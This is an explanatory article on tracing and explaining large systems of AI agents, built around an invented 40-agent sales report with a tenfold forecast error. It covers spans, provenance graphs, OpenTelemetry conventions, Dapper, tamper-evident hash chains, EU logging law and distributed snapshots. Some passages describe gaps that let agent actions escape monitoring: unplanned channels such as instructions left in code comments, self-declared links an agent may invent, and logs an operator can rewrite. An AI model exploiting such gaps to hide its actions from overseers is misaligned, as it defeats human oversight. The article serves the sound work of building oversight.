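# Tracing and explaining what large systems of autonomous agents do

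## What tracing and explaining mean in a system of many agents

An AI agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, toward a goal someone gives it. The tools may include a search engine, a database, a programming environment or other agents. Anthropic describes agents as language models "using tools in a loop", and a multi-agent system as several of them working together. Tracing such a system means following what each part did and connecting an output with the inputs and steps behind it. Explaining it means giving a person an account of why it did what it did. A person can attempt both for one agent that takes twenty steps by reading the whole transcript, but nobody can do that for hundreds of agents running at once. The work then depends on keeping records and judging carefully what they can prove.

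Agents are seldom the only components in a system. A component is anything that acts or transforms data, such as an agent, a tool, a memory store, a forecasting model or a job that refills a table every night. A trace is the stored record of one run, with its inputs, messages, tool calls, results and outputs. Engineers assemble it from smaller records called spans, one for each operation. Provenance, which people who work on data pipelines call lineage, is the record of which inputs, steps and components produced a given item, such as a single number in a report. That number's provenance may extend across several traces, or beyond them to a data job that nobody thought of as part of the run.

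Traceability is the degree to which someone can follow an output back to the inputs and steps that produced it. Food companies, for example, use batch codes to work out which packets to recall after a contamination. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and usable account of why the system behaved as it did. A system can have one without the other. A complete archive of several million messages makes an output traceable, but a reader may still be unable to get a usable account from it. An agent's fluent summary of its own reasons is easy to use, but it may be false.

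Someone who asks what a large system of agents is doing may want to know what is happening in it now, where a particular output came from, or which part caused a particular result. These questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one may not help with another.

### The sales report

In an invented example, a company assigns 40 agents to write a sales report. A coordinator divides the job among five group leads, who divide their parts among 34 workers. Together, the 40 agents take 6,000 steps. The finished report forecasts sales of 4.2 million units, but the correct figure is 420,000.

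Workers 17 and 23 had both read the figure from the same table, which a forecasting model fills every night. One of the model's input columns had changed from packs of ten to single units, so its numbers grew tenfold while sales did not, and the forecast rose with them. A checking agent, also one of the 34 workers, approved the report.

The layout is ordinary. Google's manual page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a feature of its Antigravity development tool that runs named agents in parallel, has them coordinate on a shared message board, and adds a verifier that checks their work.

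A manager who checks on the run halfway through wants to know which of the forty agents are working, which are waiting, and what task each one has, all at roughly the same moment. This snapshot can be accurate even if a draft already contains the wrong figure. A reader of the finished report who asks where 4.2 million came from needs to trace the figure from the sentence back to a worker's draft, then to the table, and then to the forecasting model and its input column. The trace also shows that the two workers who arrived at the same number read it from the same place, so their agreement does not confirm it.

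No step on the path is labeled as the fault, though. Somebody changed the unit of a column, the forecasting model accepted inputs ten times their usual size, two workers copied an implausible number, and the checker let it through. Choosing among these requires asking what would have happened if each had gone differently. If a more skeptical agent replaces worker 17, the wrong figure may still reach the report through worker 23, but restoring the column's old unit removes the error.

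### How large real systems are

Forty agents make a small system by the standards of late 2026. In September OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group with on the order of 10,000 agents running at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. A person reading one message every second, without sleeping, would need about a month to read them all. A related result about fluids without viscosity took nearly 100 agents and some fifty hours.

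Software companies run systems of hundreds of agents on more routine work. At Cursor, which makes a programming tool, planner agents split a goal into pieces and worker agents carry them out. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that an earlier version of the system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour, and that the current one peaks at around 1,000 a second. Cursor had to write its own version-control software to keep up. The software is also useful for tracing, because every change passes through it and collisions between agents first become visible there.

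Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a third case. The programmer Jarred Sumner used hundreds of parallel agents, with two reviewers on each file, to translate the software project Bun from one programming language to another. The translation came to about 750,000 lines of code and took eleven days.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that humans can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and wants large swarms outlawed. The estimate is plausible if keeping track means reading what the agents do as they do it. But nobody reads a bank's transactions as they happen, and the bank can still find out afterwards where a payment went. How many agents people can answer for depends a good deal on what they can reconstruct later, which depends on the quality of the records.

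Records of the run may not be enough to trace a result, as the Navier–Stokes case showed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working together on related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and "did not get an answer". OpenAI wrote in its announcement of 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It also said that the proofs differ significantly.

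This is the question of where an output came from, applied to a famous result. Even a flawless trace of all 88 hours would not settle it, because the trace starts when the agents start, and the disputed link, if there is one, is further back, in the training data.

### Four ways one step can stand to another

Even if the company in the invented case had logged all 6,000 steps in order, each with its time, much of the explanation would not be in the log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording and checking what agents do, explains why. It represents a run as a graph. The points are artefacts (a document, a tool's output, a sentence in a draft) and occurrences (a tool call, a step of reasoning), and each line between two points is labelled with the kind of relation it stands for. The survey defines nine such relations. For most purposes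 it is enough to distinguish four things that readers of logs easily confuse: one step may follow another, take content from it, happen because of it, or draw support from it.

Worker 12 finishes a paragraph on office rents, and one second later worker 23 opens the forecast table. We know only that the second event followed the first, so Wang and colleagues do not draw a line between them in the graph. They record time order as a timestamp on each step, because adjacency in a log does not establish dependence. When dozens of agents run in parallel, almost every step comes just after something unrelated. They also warn that a missing line means only that nobody has established a dependence, so one may still exist.

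Content passes from one text to another when the later text is a transformation of the earlier one, by copying, extraction, summary, translation or aggregation. For example, worker 17 might copy 4.2 million from the table into a draft. It is not enough that the two texts share a topic, or that the source was in the model's context, which is the text the model can read as it writes. The transformation can contain errors. If worker 17 had misread the table and written 42 million, the content would still have come from the table.

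Causation is another kind of link. Suppose a group lead sees the forecast of 4.2 million in the table, notices that the warehouses could never hold so much, and starts an extra worker on a page about storage. With 420,000 in the table, the lead would not have started that page. The page need not mention the forecast, so a search for matching text would miss the connection. To test for causation, one removes or alters the earlier item and checks whether the later step changes. Wang and colleagues distinguish between earlier items that determine whether a step happens and those that affect only how it happens. The storage page exists because of the figure in the table, whereas worker 17's paragraph was due in any case and the figure affected only its content.

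Finally, one item can support another. Last year's sales ledger, with its total of about 400,000 units, supports a forecast of 420,000 even if no agent ever opened it. A third party can judge this from the contents of the two items alone. Under the survey's definition, the source, *taken as given*, must raise the warrant for the claim above a threshold that the judges fixed beforehand. Because the source is taken as given, the faulty table supports the faulty sentence. A checking agent that only compares the report with the table will find that they agree and pass the report, and by this definition it has made no mistake. To check whether the table itself is right, the agent would have needed something like the ledger.

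Worker 17's paragraph has all four relations to the table: it came later, it took its number from the table, it would have read differently if the table had held another number, and the table supports it. In ordinary cases the four hold together, which is probably why people treat them as one. But one can hold without another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a false item in an agent's memory causes an action but does not justify it. A record with only one kind of link, "influenced", could not represent that difference.

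### Recorded, inferred and declared links

The survey also classifies links by how we know they exist. Some are recorded by the software that runs the agents, and Wang and colleagues call these "instrumented". Others are inferred afterwards by a person or another model. The rest are declared, which means an agent reported them about itself. If worker 23 adds the footnote "source: sales ledger", that link is declared, and worker 23 may never have opened the ledger. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest.

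Very little falls under the recorded kind. The software records what it handed to each step and what came out. If worker 17 received ten tables, the log shows that ten tables were used, but not which of them made a difference. Deciding whether content passed from an input to an output also takes judgement. The log shows the forecast table going in and a paragraph with 4.2 million coming out, and somebody then matches the two numbers. The match is convincing, but worker 17 could have taken the figure from a message by worker 23. Whether one text supports another is always a judgement, and two judges with different thresholds can disagree about the same pair of texts. Causes are mostly inferred as well, except when the software itself launches a step in response to an event. For example, when a failed database query sets off an automatic retry, the log can record that directly.

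Recorded links may have been altered after they were logged. None of the agent systems that Wang and colleagues compare is reported to protect its traces against this, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is easy to mistake for the same sort of evidence as the tool calls logged beside it. Because the model wrote the text, any link that someone reads off it is declared. If a worker's reasoning contains the sentence "I compared this with last year's total", the log shows that the worker produced the sentence. Showing that a comparison took place, or that it affected anything, requires other evidence.

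Any claim about responsibility is an inference, however detailed the log and however obvious the culprit. To hold worker 17 responsible for the wrong forecast is to say, at the least, that the report would have come out differently had worker 17 acted differently, and the log contains only the run that happened. Even when the log shows that an error set off the automatic retry, it doesn't show whether the report would have been different without the retry. Investigators can support an inference better by rerunning the recorded run with one step changed, removing an input, planting a fault on purpose, or tracking how information flows through the system. Responsibility also includes whose job it was to notice that a column had changed its unit, which no rerun can establish. That depends on what the company had asked of each agent and each employee.

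Wang and colleagues recommend that a company auditing its agents log each step, rather than every token as it will tend to do if the budget allows. They would spend the money on the means to rerun steps and on a written procedure for judging support, because even a very detailed log records only what happened, not what depended on what. They argue from definitions and not from a trial of the two budgets, but it is hard to find a flaw in the reasoning. The log does need to keep the exact inputs to each step, because without them nobody can rerun the step to infer what depended on what.

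## Recording what each component did so that the records join up

The 6,000 steps behind the sales report are recorded in separate logs kept by the agents' software, the database and the company that hosts the model, often on machines whose clocks disagree. Sorting all the records by time would not show which ones belong together. Engineers of ordinary software had the same problem long before there were AI agents. They developed distributed tracing, which gives each piece of work an identifier and passes it along with every request.

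### How the identifiers travel

A manager asks for the report. The software that runs the coordinator generates a long random number, the trace identifier, and opens a span with its own number for the coordinator's work. When the coordinator launches group lead 2, its software sends both numbers along with the instructions. The lead's software opens a new span, copies the trace identifier into it and records the coordinator's span as the parent. The same steps repeat when lead 2 launches worker 17 and when worker 17 calls a tool.

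Each program sends its finished spans to a central store, in whatever order they finish. The store gathers all the spans with the same trace identifier and follows the parent pointers to rebuild the tree. Six of the spans from the sales report might look like this, all with the trace identifier 7c1e:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | `invoke_agent coordinator` | 09:00:00 | 10:12:40 |
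| 02 | 01 | `invoke_agent lead_2` | 09:00:20 | 09:41:10 |
| 03 | 02 | `invoke_agent worker_17` | 09:01:05 | 09:09:30 |
| 04 | 03 | `execute_tool read_table` | 09:02:10 | 09:02:11 |
| 05 | 03 | `chat` | 09:02:12 | 09:02:40 |
| 06 | 02 | `invoke_agent worker_23` | 09:01:06 | 09:12:15 |

Span 05 is the call in which the language model wrote worker 17's paragraph. The parent column leads from there to worker 17, then to lead 2, then to the coordinator, so nobody had to compare clocks to trace the call. The programs also didn't need a central service to assign span numbers. If each program draws its numbers at random from all 64-bit integers, the chance that any two of 6,000 spans share one is about one in a trillion.

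A parent pointer records only which operation launched which. Spans 04 and 05 are both children of worker 17, but the tree does not show that the number in the paragraph came from the table. The forecasting model that filled the table is missing from the tree because it ran overnight under its own trace.

### Dapper, and why its sampling does not suit agents

The best-known early tracing system is Dapper, which Google built for its own services. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, running services that different teams maintained. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, report that even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a request was slow. Researchers elsewhere had tried to work out a request's path statistically, from when messages were sent and received. Their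 method needs no change to the programs, but it takes a lot of data, and every link it produces is inferred. Dapper's designers made the programs attach identifiers instead. This took little work because nearly all of Google's programs called one another through the same few libraries. The core of the recording code was under 1,000 lines in one programming language and under 800 in another.

The main worry was that tracing would slow services down. When Google traced every request in a web-search cluster, the average response time rose by 16.3 percent. Tracing one request in 16 added about 2 percent, which was within the measurement error. Dapper's first production version traced an average of one request in 1,024, and at that rate the slowdown was too small to detect. That sample was enough for busy services, where a pattern worth noticing would turn up thousands of times, but it could miss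 important events in quieter ones. By 2010 the team was therefore introducing sampling rates that rose when traffic fell.

Dapper's collectors sampled the data a second time to save storage. They converted each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept a span only if the number fell below a cutoff. All spans in a trace share its identifier, so the collectors kept or dropped each trace as a whole. If each machine had instead decided at random, with even odds, whether to keep each span, a chain of five spans would have survived intact one time in 32.

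A company that writes one sales report a month and traces one run in 1,024 would wait about 85 years, on average, for the trace of a single report. A reader who doubts the 4.2 million figure needs the trace of this particular report. Choosing the interesting runs to trace is also hard. Software that decides at the start of a run has little information beyond the operation and the model's name. If it decides at the end, it can look for errors, but the run that produced the sales report finished without any.

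The old reason for sampling, tracing overhead, mostly no longer applies. Dapper took about 200 nanoseconds to create a span, so creating spans for all 6,000 steps would take about a millisecond, while a single call to a language model often takes seconds. At Dapper's average of 426 bytes per span, the whole tree would fill 2.6 megabytes.

The text takes up more room. If each step has 50,000 tokens of input, the inputs for the run come to more than a gigabyte. Most of that is repeated, because an agent's context grows only a little from one step to the next, so a store that keeps each message once and lists which messages each step received needs far less space. Even the 130 billion output tokens of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would fit in roughly half a terabyte, and Google was writing more than a terabyte of Dapper traces a day in 2010. Even if nobody can read it all, most companies can probably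 afford to keep everything for a while.

### Common names for what agents do

Google could add nearly all the recording code it needed by changing a few libraries. But companies that run agents use frameworks from many makers, and each framework may record the same event under a different name. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes recording code and a shared vocabulary to prevent this. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), people working separately can write recording code for different libraries in different languages, and their records will still describe a web request in the same way.

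The vocabulary for agents is less settled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the operation names in the table above, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. It also defines fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Every agent span must include the operation and the model's provider. Most other fields depend on what information the software has available. Message text is opt-in, so a trace can follow the conventions fully and still omit everything worker 17 read or wrote. The provider field can also be wrong, because some services pass requests on to other companies' models and the recording software may not detect this.

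The names also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions or changes in each of five successive releases. One change replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of older recording software to keep the old names by default, so that existing users' searches keep working. As a result, two frameworks in one company can put the provider in different fields, and a search on one field will miss the agents that use the other. In May 2026 the agent conventions still had the status "Development". They have since moved to their own repository, which TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, describes as still in development.

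Somebody also has to find where recording code can attach to each new framework, write that code, and repair it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of this work and engineers review the plan and the code. If that works well, gaps in coverage should take less work to close.

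### Recording things as well as operations

Spans describe operations, but the reader of the report wants the history of the number 4.2 million. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a model that covers both operations and the history of things. It has entities (a table, a draft), activities (reading, writing) and agents, meaning the people, organizations or programs that bear responsibility. In PROV's terms, span 04 is an activity that *used* Monday night's version of the forecast table, and span 05 *generated* a draft. The draft also *derives from* the table, a link that the span tree lacks.

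PROV can record that link, but someone still has to infer it. A PROV-style graph makes the inferred link easier to record because it treats a tool call and its result as separate items, so later steps can point to the result alone. An ordinary log puts the call, its arguments and its result in one entry.

PROV-AGENT, a 2025 version of PROV for AI agents, represents their prompts, responses, decisions and tool use. Wang and colleagues' nine relations build on PROV itself. Seven have a counterpart in PROV, though four of those counterparts are weaker. The other two, support and contradiction, have none, because PROV records how things came about and does not compare their contents. A pure PROV record therefore has no relation for stating that last year's sales ledger supports a forecast of 420,000.

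### How fine the record should be, and where to make it

A record of the whole run, with its inputs, output and software versions, is enough to show that the sales report came from these forty agents. A record of each step shows that worker 17 read the table. For some tools, an investigator also needs a record of where each argument came from. Suppose a worker opens a web page and later sends an email. The step record contains both events, but it does not show whether the recipient's address came from the manager's instructions or from the web page, where an attacker might have planted it. For most readers, the most detailed record is one that ties each claim in the report to its sources.

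Wang and colleagues match the level to the purpose, using steps for debugging, arguments for safety and claims for checking facts. A reasonable default for the sales report would be to record steps throughout, trace the origin of arguments for any tool that can send, pay or delete, and link claims to sources only for figures that people will act on.

The recording code can sit inside the agents' software or outside it. Code on the inside can record that worker 17 called `read_table` while writing about the forecast, but it misses anything the framework does not route through it. A recorder at the boundary of the operating system picks up programs and network traffic without the framework's help. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of such a recorder in October. It uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small programs inside the core of the operating system, to trace a running application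 without changes to its source code. It can also add trace identifiers to the logs an application already writes. Without these identifiers, many engineers search the logs by time and hope to find the right entries, according to OpenTelemetry's *Zero-code trace-log correlation with OBI* (2026).

Records made from outside a program don't show which task or agent caused an event. If forty agents run inside one program, the operating system records one program making many requests. Records from outside and inside the program are most useful together, because a network connection without a matching span means the inner recorder missed something.

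### How long to keep it, and who may read it

Google's engineers wanted to keep Dapper's traces for at least two weeks. That may be enough to fix a slow service, but an inflated forecast might not be noticed until the warehouses fill up three months later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies store complete inputs and outputs for a default period, extend it when an investigation calls for more, and keep logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. It points to Anthropic as a model. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had found a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so they have to keep their own copies if they want to investigate later.

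The longer a company keeps the text, the more sensitive data it exposes, because prompts and tool results contain customers' names, salaries and sometimes passwords. Dapper mostly avoided this problem by recording the names of operations but no data, unless a developer chose to add some. That approach would not work for agents, because an investigator needs to see what worker 17 read to explain what it wrote.

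Another of Google's practices is better suited to agent systems. To find out which search queries were slow, engineers took the queries from a separate secured store and matched them to Dapper's traces by trace identifier. A company could similarly let all its engineers see the span tree but restrict access to the text, using the same identifiers to join the two. It could then delete the text earlier than the tree, but after that it could not rerun anything.

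### What a later rerun needs

Rerunning a step with one thing changed, the usual way to test who caused a fault, puts the heaviest demands on the record, because everything else has to stay as it was. On the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues, an investigator would need:

- the complete context that the model received, including the developer's standing instructions and every document and message in it
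- the exact version of the model, and of the surrounding code that assembled the prompt and processed the answer
- the settings, including the temperature and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices
- the version of each tool, the arguments it received and everything it returned, errors included
- the state of whatever the tool acted on, before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart

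Tool results are easy to leave out of the records, but investigators may need them later. The forecasting model refills its table every night. If span 04 contains only the table's name, an investigator who reruns worker 17 after someone has repaired the column will get 420,000 and see no sign of the fault. If the span contains the result itself, the investigator can give worker 17 the same faulty table again. Saved results also let an investigator rerun a step that sent an email without sending a second one.

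Rerunning a model call from a complete record may still produce different output. Under OpenTelemetry's definition, requests with the same seed are only "more likely to return same result", and the provider may have since retired the model version. If someone changes something and the rerun's output differs, that one result is weak evidence that the change caused the difference.

### Where the links break

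Identifiers travel with calls, but agents also pass a lot of information to one another without calls. If worker 12 posts a note on a shared message board, and worker 30 reads it an hour later and changes plans, the trace contains a write under worker 12 and a read under worker 30, with nothing linking them. Storing the writer's span identifier with the note lets the reader's span point back to the writer's. The board must also keep old versions. Otherwise, if worker 12 overwrites the note, the record that worker 30 "read note 5" no longer shows which text it read. Wang and colleagues treat the order of versions as something software can log only if the store numbers them; otherwise, someone has to infer it.

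Files and tables also need to carry the identifier of the span that wrote them. If a nightly job stamps its span identifier on the forecast table, an investigator can go from the trace of the report to the trace of the forecast. Following a single row or column further back takes other tools.

Records can also fail to join up when one program starts another. An agent may start a shell (a program that runs typed commands), which starts a build tool, which starts a dozen tests. OpenTelemetry's *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) explains that the spans end up in separate traces unless each program passes the identifiers to the next. The proposed fix puts the identifiers into environment variables, the named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. In September OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to get the method ready for a stable release.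 The gap is larger for agents that write and run code than for most ordinary software, because these agents constantly start chains of programs.

Agents can communicate through channels that nobody planned. For example, one agent might leave an instruction in a code comment, and another might find and follow it. No recorder attaches an identifier to the comment, because nobody thought of it as a message.

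Google had a milder version of this problem. A small number of its programs communicated through libraries that Dapper did not cover, and in 73 applications developers had to pass the identifiers by hand. Sigelman and colleagues believed that nearly every program at Google supported tracing, but they could only estimate the share, because a program that produces no traces does not appear in the tracing system. Dapper also linked some unrelated events. The same error can occur with agents. If a long-running worker takes on a new job while its software still holds the old identifier, all its new work appears in the old trace.

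### Whose authority an agent acted on

Suppose worker 23 emails the draft forecast to a supplier. The parent pointers lead from the email back through worker 23, lead 2 and the coordinator to the manager's request. But the manager asked for a report, and the tree contains no permission to send anything outside the company. The mail server's log adds only the name of the account that sent the message. If all forty agents share one account, the log does not show which agent sent it.

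OpenTelemetry's fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show which agent acted, but not on whose behalf. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent got access to each tool. The user or the developer may have supplied a password, or the agent may have opened its own account. Some of this never reaches the log. For example, when an agent works in a browser, the saved screens may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session.

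A usable record of a permission would name the person who gave it, what it covered and when it expired. Each span that relied on the permission would point to that record. PROV's relation for one agent acting on behalf of another fits this case well. OpenTelemetry can carry extra items, known as baggage, alongside the trace identifiers, and these could include the permission's identifier. A component along the way could change the baggage, so the mail server should look up the permission itself before it sends anything.

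### Records that reveal tampering

These records are less useful if someone can change them afterwards. The company that runs the agents normally holds the log, which may make that company look bad. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of tracing systems such as AgentOps, AgentTrace and PROV-AGENT don't mention signatures or other protection, though some of the systems may have them.

One known remedy is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some content. In a hash chain, the program computes each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version, the program starts from zero and, for each record, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first two records contain the forecast in thousands of units, and the third contains a 1 for "approved".

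| Record | Number | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Worker 17 reads the table | 4,200 | 212 | 420 |
| 2. Worker 17 writes the paragraph | 4,200 | 699 | 161 |
| 3. The checker approves | 1 | 906 | 131 |

Suppose the team responsible for the table changes the first record from 4,200 to 420, so that worker 17 appears to have misread a correct table. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets a fingerprint of 420 where the log has 212, and every later fingerprint is wrong as well. With numbers this small, a forger could find a different edit that gives 212, but real systems use hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

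A simpler option for the forger is to edit the first record and then replace the whole column with 420, 161 and 131, which makes the new chain consistent. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that chains an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in this way. It explains that detecting such a rewrite also requires a witness outside the operator's control, who regularly stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If the witness holds "3 records, 906", the rewritten chain fails the test, and so does a chain with a record missing. The operator can still rewrite anything added since the witness last stored these values. If the recorder never captured an action, neither the chain nor the witness will reveal it.

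Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries in its log instead of raw arguments, which helps with privacy but means that calls can't be rerun from the log. A company could keep the full text in its secured store and use the hashes to prove that the text hasn't changed. Few companies have done this. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, told Zorz that most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

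### What the law requires

European Union law requires some AI systems to keep logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organizations that use the systems. The most specific requirements apply to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not prescribe technical methods such as spans or hash chains, but the international standards bodies ISO and IEC took up the technical side in a project on AI system logging, numbered 24970. A tool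 that forecasts a company's own sales would most likely fall outside the high-risk category, in which case these articles would not require the forty agents to keep any log.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone planning around these dates will need to check the Act's current text.

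Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for such models, under which companies would report the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a company that had logged very little could meet the requirement with a very short report.

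## Saying what every component is doing at one moment

A manager who checks on the sales report halfway through needs the current state of all forty agents and cannot wait for the finished trace. The store receives only finished spans, so it may have nothing yet about a task that an agent started eight minutes ago. The manager has to work out the current state from forty status reports that describe slightly different moments.

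Suppose worker 17 hands the job of drawing the forecast chart to worker 23, in a message that leaves at 9:05:02 and arrives at 9:05:04. A status page queries worker 17 at 9:05:00 and worker 23 at 9:05:05, and both report that they have the job. If the page queries them in the opposite order at those times, both report that they don't. The manager sees what looks like duplicated work or a lost job, though every answer was true when the agent gave it.

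A correct picture has to include the messages in transit as well as the agents. At 9:05:03 the chart was on its way, so even if both workers were asked at exactly that instant and answered correctly, neither would mention it.

Mattern, in *Logical Time*, mentions the population census as an everyday example. A family that moves house during the count can be counted twice or not at all, so many censuses ask people where they were on one particular night. This works because everyone roughly agrees on when that night was.

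### What "before" means without a shared clock

The clocks on different computers may not agree closely enough to show the order of events that are milliseconds apart. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives the typical error of a crystal-controlled clock as about one part in a million, or nearly a tenth of a second a day. Two clocks can also drift in opposite directions. Software can correct them over a network, but a small difference always remains.

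Lamport therefore defined order without using clocks at all. The definition treats each process, meaning anything that does one thing after another, as a sequence of events. One event *happened before* another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Both events belong to the same process, and the first comes earlier in it.
- The first event is the sending of a message, and the second is the receipt of that message.
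- A chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second.

If worker 17 reads the table and then messages lead 2, and lead 2 then messages worker 23, the reading happened before worker 23 got its message. If worker 12 meanwhile writes a paragraph on office rents and exchanges no messages with any of them, the writing is *concurrent* with the reading. Its timestamp may be earlier or later, but neither event could have affected the other.

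This makes happened-before more informative than a pair of timestamps but weaker than a causal link, because it shows only that one event could have influenced another.

The difficulty remains even with a central coordinator. In a version of one of Lamport's examples, worker 12 asks the coordinator for the company's only licence to a database, then tells worker 30 about the request, and worker 30 asks for the licence too. If worker 30's request arrives first, a coordinator that lists requests by arrival gets the order wrong, because worker 12's request happened before worker 30's.

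Messages sent outside the system can cause it to order events wrongly, and the error won't be visible in its own records. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no information about the call. A manager who reads one agent's draft and then types an instruction to another agent also links the two events in a way the system doesn't record.

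### Taking a consistent snapshot of three agents

A consistent snapshot is a picture of all components that shows no effect without its cause. If it shows a message as received, it must also show it as sent. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a way to take one while the system keeps running. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, which takes several photographers who cannot all take their pictures at the same instant and must work while the birds keep moving.

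Their method uses a special message called a marker, which separates what a process sent before recording its state from what it sent afterwards. When a process records its state, it must send a marker on every outgoing channel before it sends anything else there. A process that receives its first marker records its own state at once, and records the channel the marker arrived on as empty. On each of its other incoming channels, it records the messages that arrive before that channel's marker as having been in transit.

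Take lead 2, worker 17 and worker 23, with a channel in each direction between every two of them. Worker 17 has the chart, worker 23 has a price check, and lead 2 has no job. The snapshot might go like this:

1. Lead 2's software starts the snapshot. It records "no jobs" and sends a marker to each worker.
2. Before the marker reaches worker 17, that worker sends the chart to worker 23.
3. Lead 2's marker reaches worker 23, whose software records "price check" and records the channel from lead 2 as empty. It sends markers to the other two agents and starts listing whatever arrives from worker 17.
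4. The chart arrives at worker 23. No marker has come from worker 17 yet, so the software lists the chart as in transit. Worker 23 can start on it immediately.
5. Lead 2's marker reaches worker 17. Its software records "no jobs", records the channel from lead 2 as empty and sends out its own markers.
6. Worker 17's marker reaches worker 23, which closes the list for that channel with the chart on it. The remaining markers arrive with nothing ahead of them, so the software records those channels as empty.

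Once collected, the pieces of the snapshot show a price check at worker 23 and a chart in transit from worker 17 to worker 23. The chart appears exactly once. If worker 17 had sent the chart after recording its own state, the marker would have been ahead of the chart in the channel, and the snapshot would have shown the chart at worker 17.

The snapshot may show a combination of states that never occurred. Suppose lead 2's software records "waiting", and a second later lead 2 starts editing. Worker 23 then finishes the price check, and its software records "idle". The snapshot shows lead 2 waiting and worker 23 idle, which were never true together. But neither change affected the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order without altering anything else in the run. Chandy and Lamport prove that, in general, the system could have passed from its state at the start of the snapshot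 to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end.

The proof also shows what a snapshot can be used for. Some properties stay true once they become true, such as "all the work is finished" or "these three agents are each waiting for the next". If the snapshot has such a property, the system still has it when the snapshot ends. If the snapshot lacks it, the system did not have it when the snapshot began, though it may have acquired it since. A manager can therefore rely on a snapshot to find a deadlock, unless someone has since intervened or a time limit has expired. Facts that can change at any time, such as "worker 17 is busy", may be out of date before anyone reads them.

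### Where agent systems break the assumptions

Chandy and Lamport assume a fixed set of processes that share no clock or memory and communicate only through known channels. They also assume that every channel delivers messages in order, without errors and after a finite delay. A path of channels must lead from the process that starts the snapshot to every other process, or some processes will never receive a marker. Systems of AI agents violate most of these assumptions, though software can restore several of them.

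It is easiest to see why messages must arrive in the order they were sent. If worker 17 sends the chart before the marker but the chart arrives after it, the snapshot omits the chart, because worker 17 has already given it up and worker 23 has stopped listing messages. If worker 17 sends the chart after the marker but the chart arrives first, the snapshot shows both workers holding it. Message queues that retry after a failure can cause either error. Numbering the messages on each channel lets the receiver put them back in order and discard duplicates.

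Agents also share message boards, files and databases, which the model does not allow. An engineer can treat the board as another process that receives posts, answers read requests and passes on markers. That doesn't work for a channel nobody planned, such as the instruction in a code comment.

The set of agents also changes. If worker 17 launches a helper before its software records its state, the record must name the helper, and the helper must get a marker. The snapshot can omit a helper launched later. The difficult part is ensuring that the software registers every launch.

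Taking the snapshot must also not disturb the work. The software around the model can copy the agent's context, its current jobs and any unanswered call without involving the model. If the marker were instead a message asking each agent to describe what it is doing, the message would become part of the agent's context and could change its next step. It would also produce the agent's own account of its work when a record is available.

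Model providers, mail servers and websites outside the company don't forward its markers, so the snapshot can show that worker 23 is waiting for an answer from the model, but not how far the provider has got with it.

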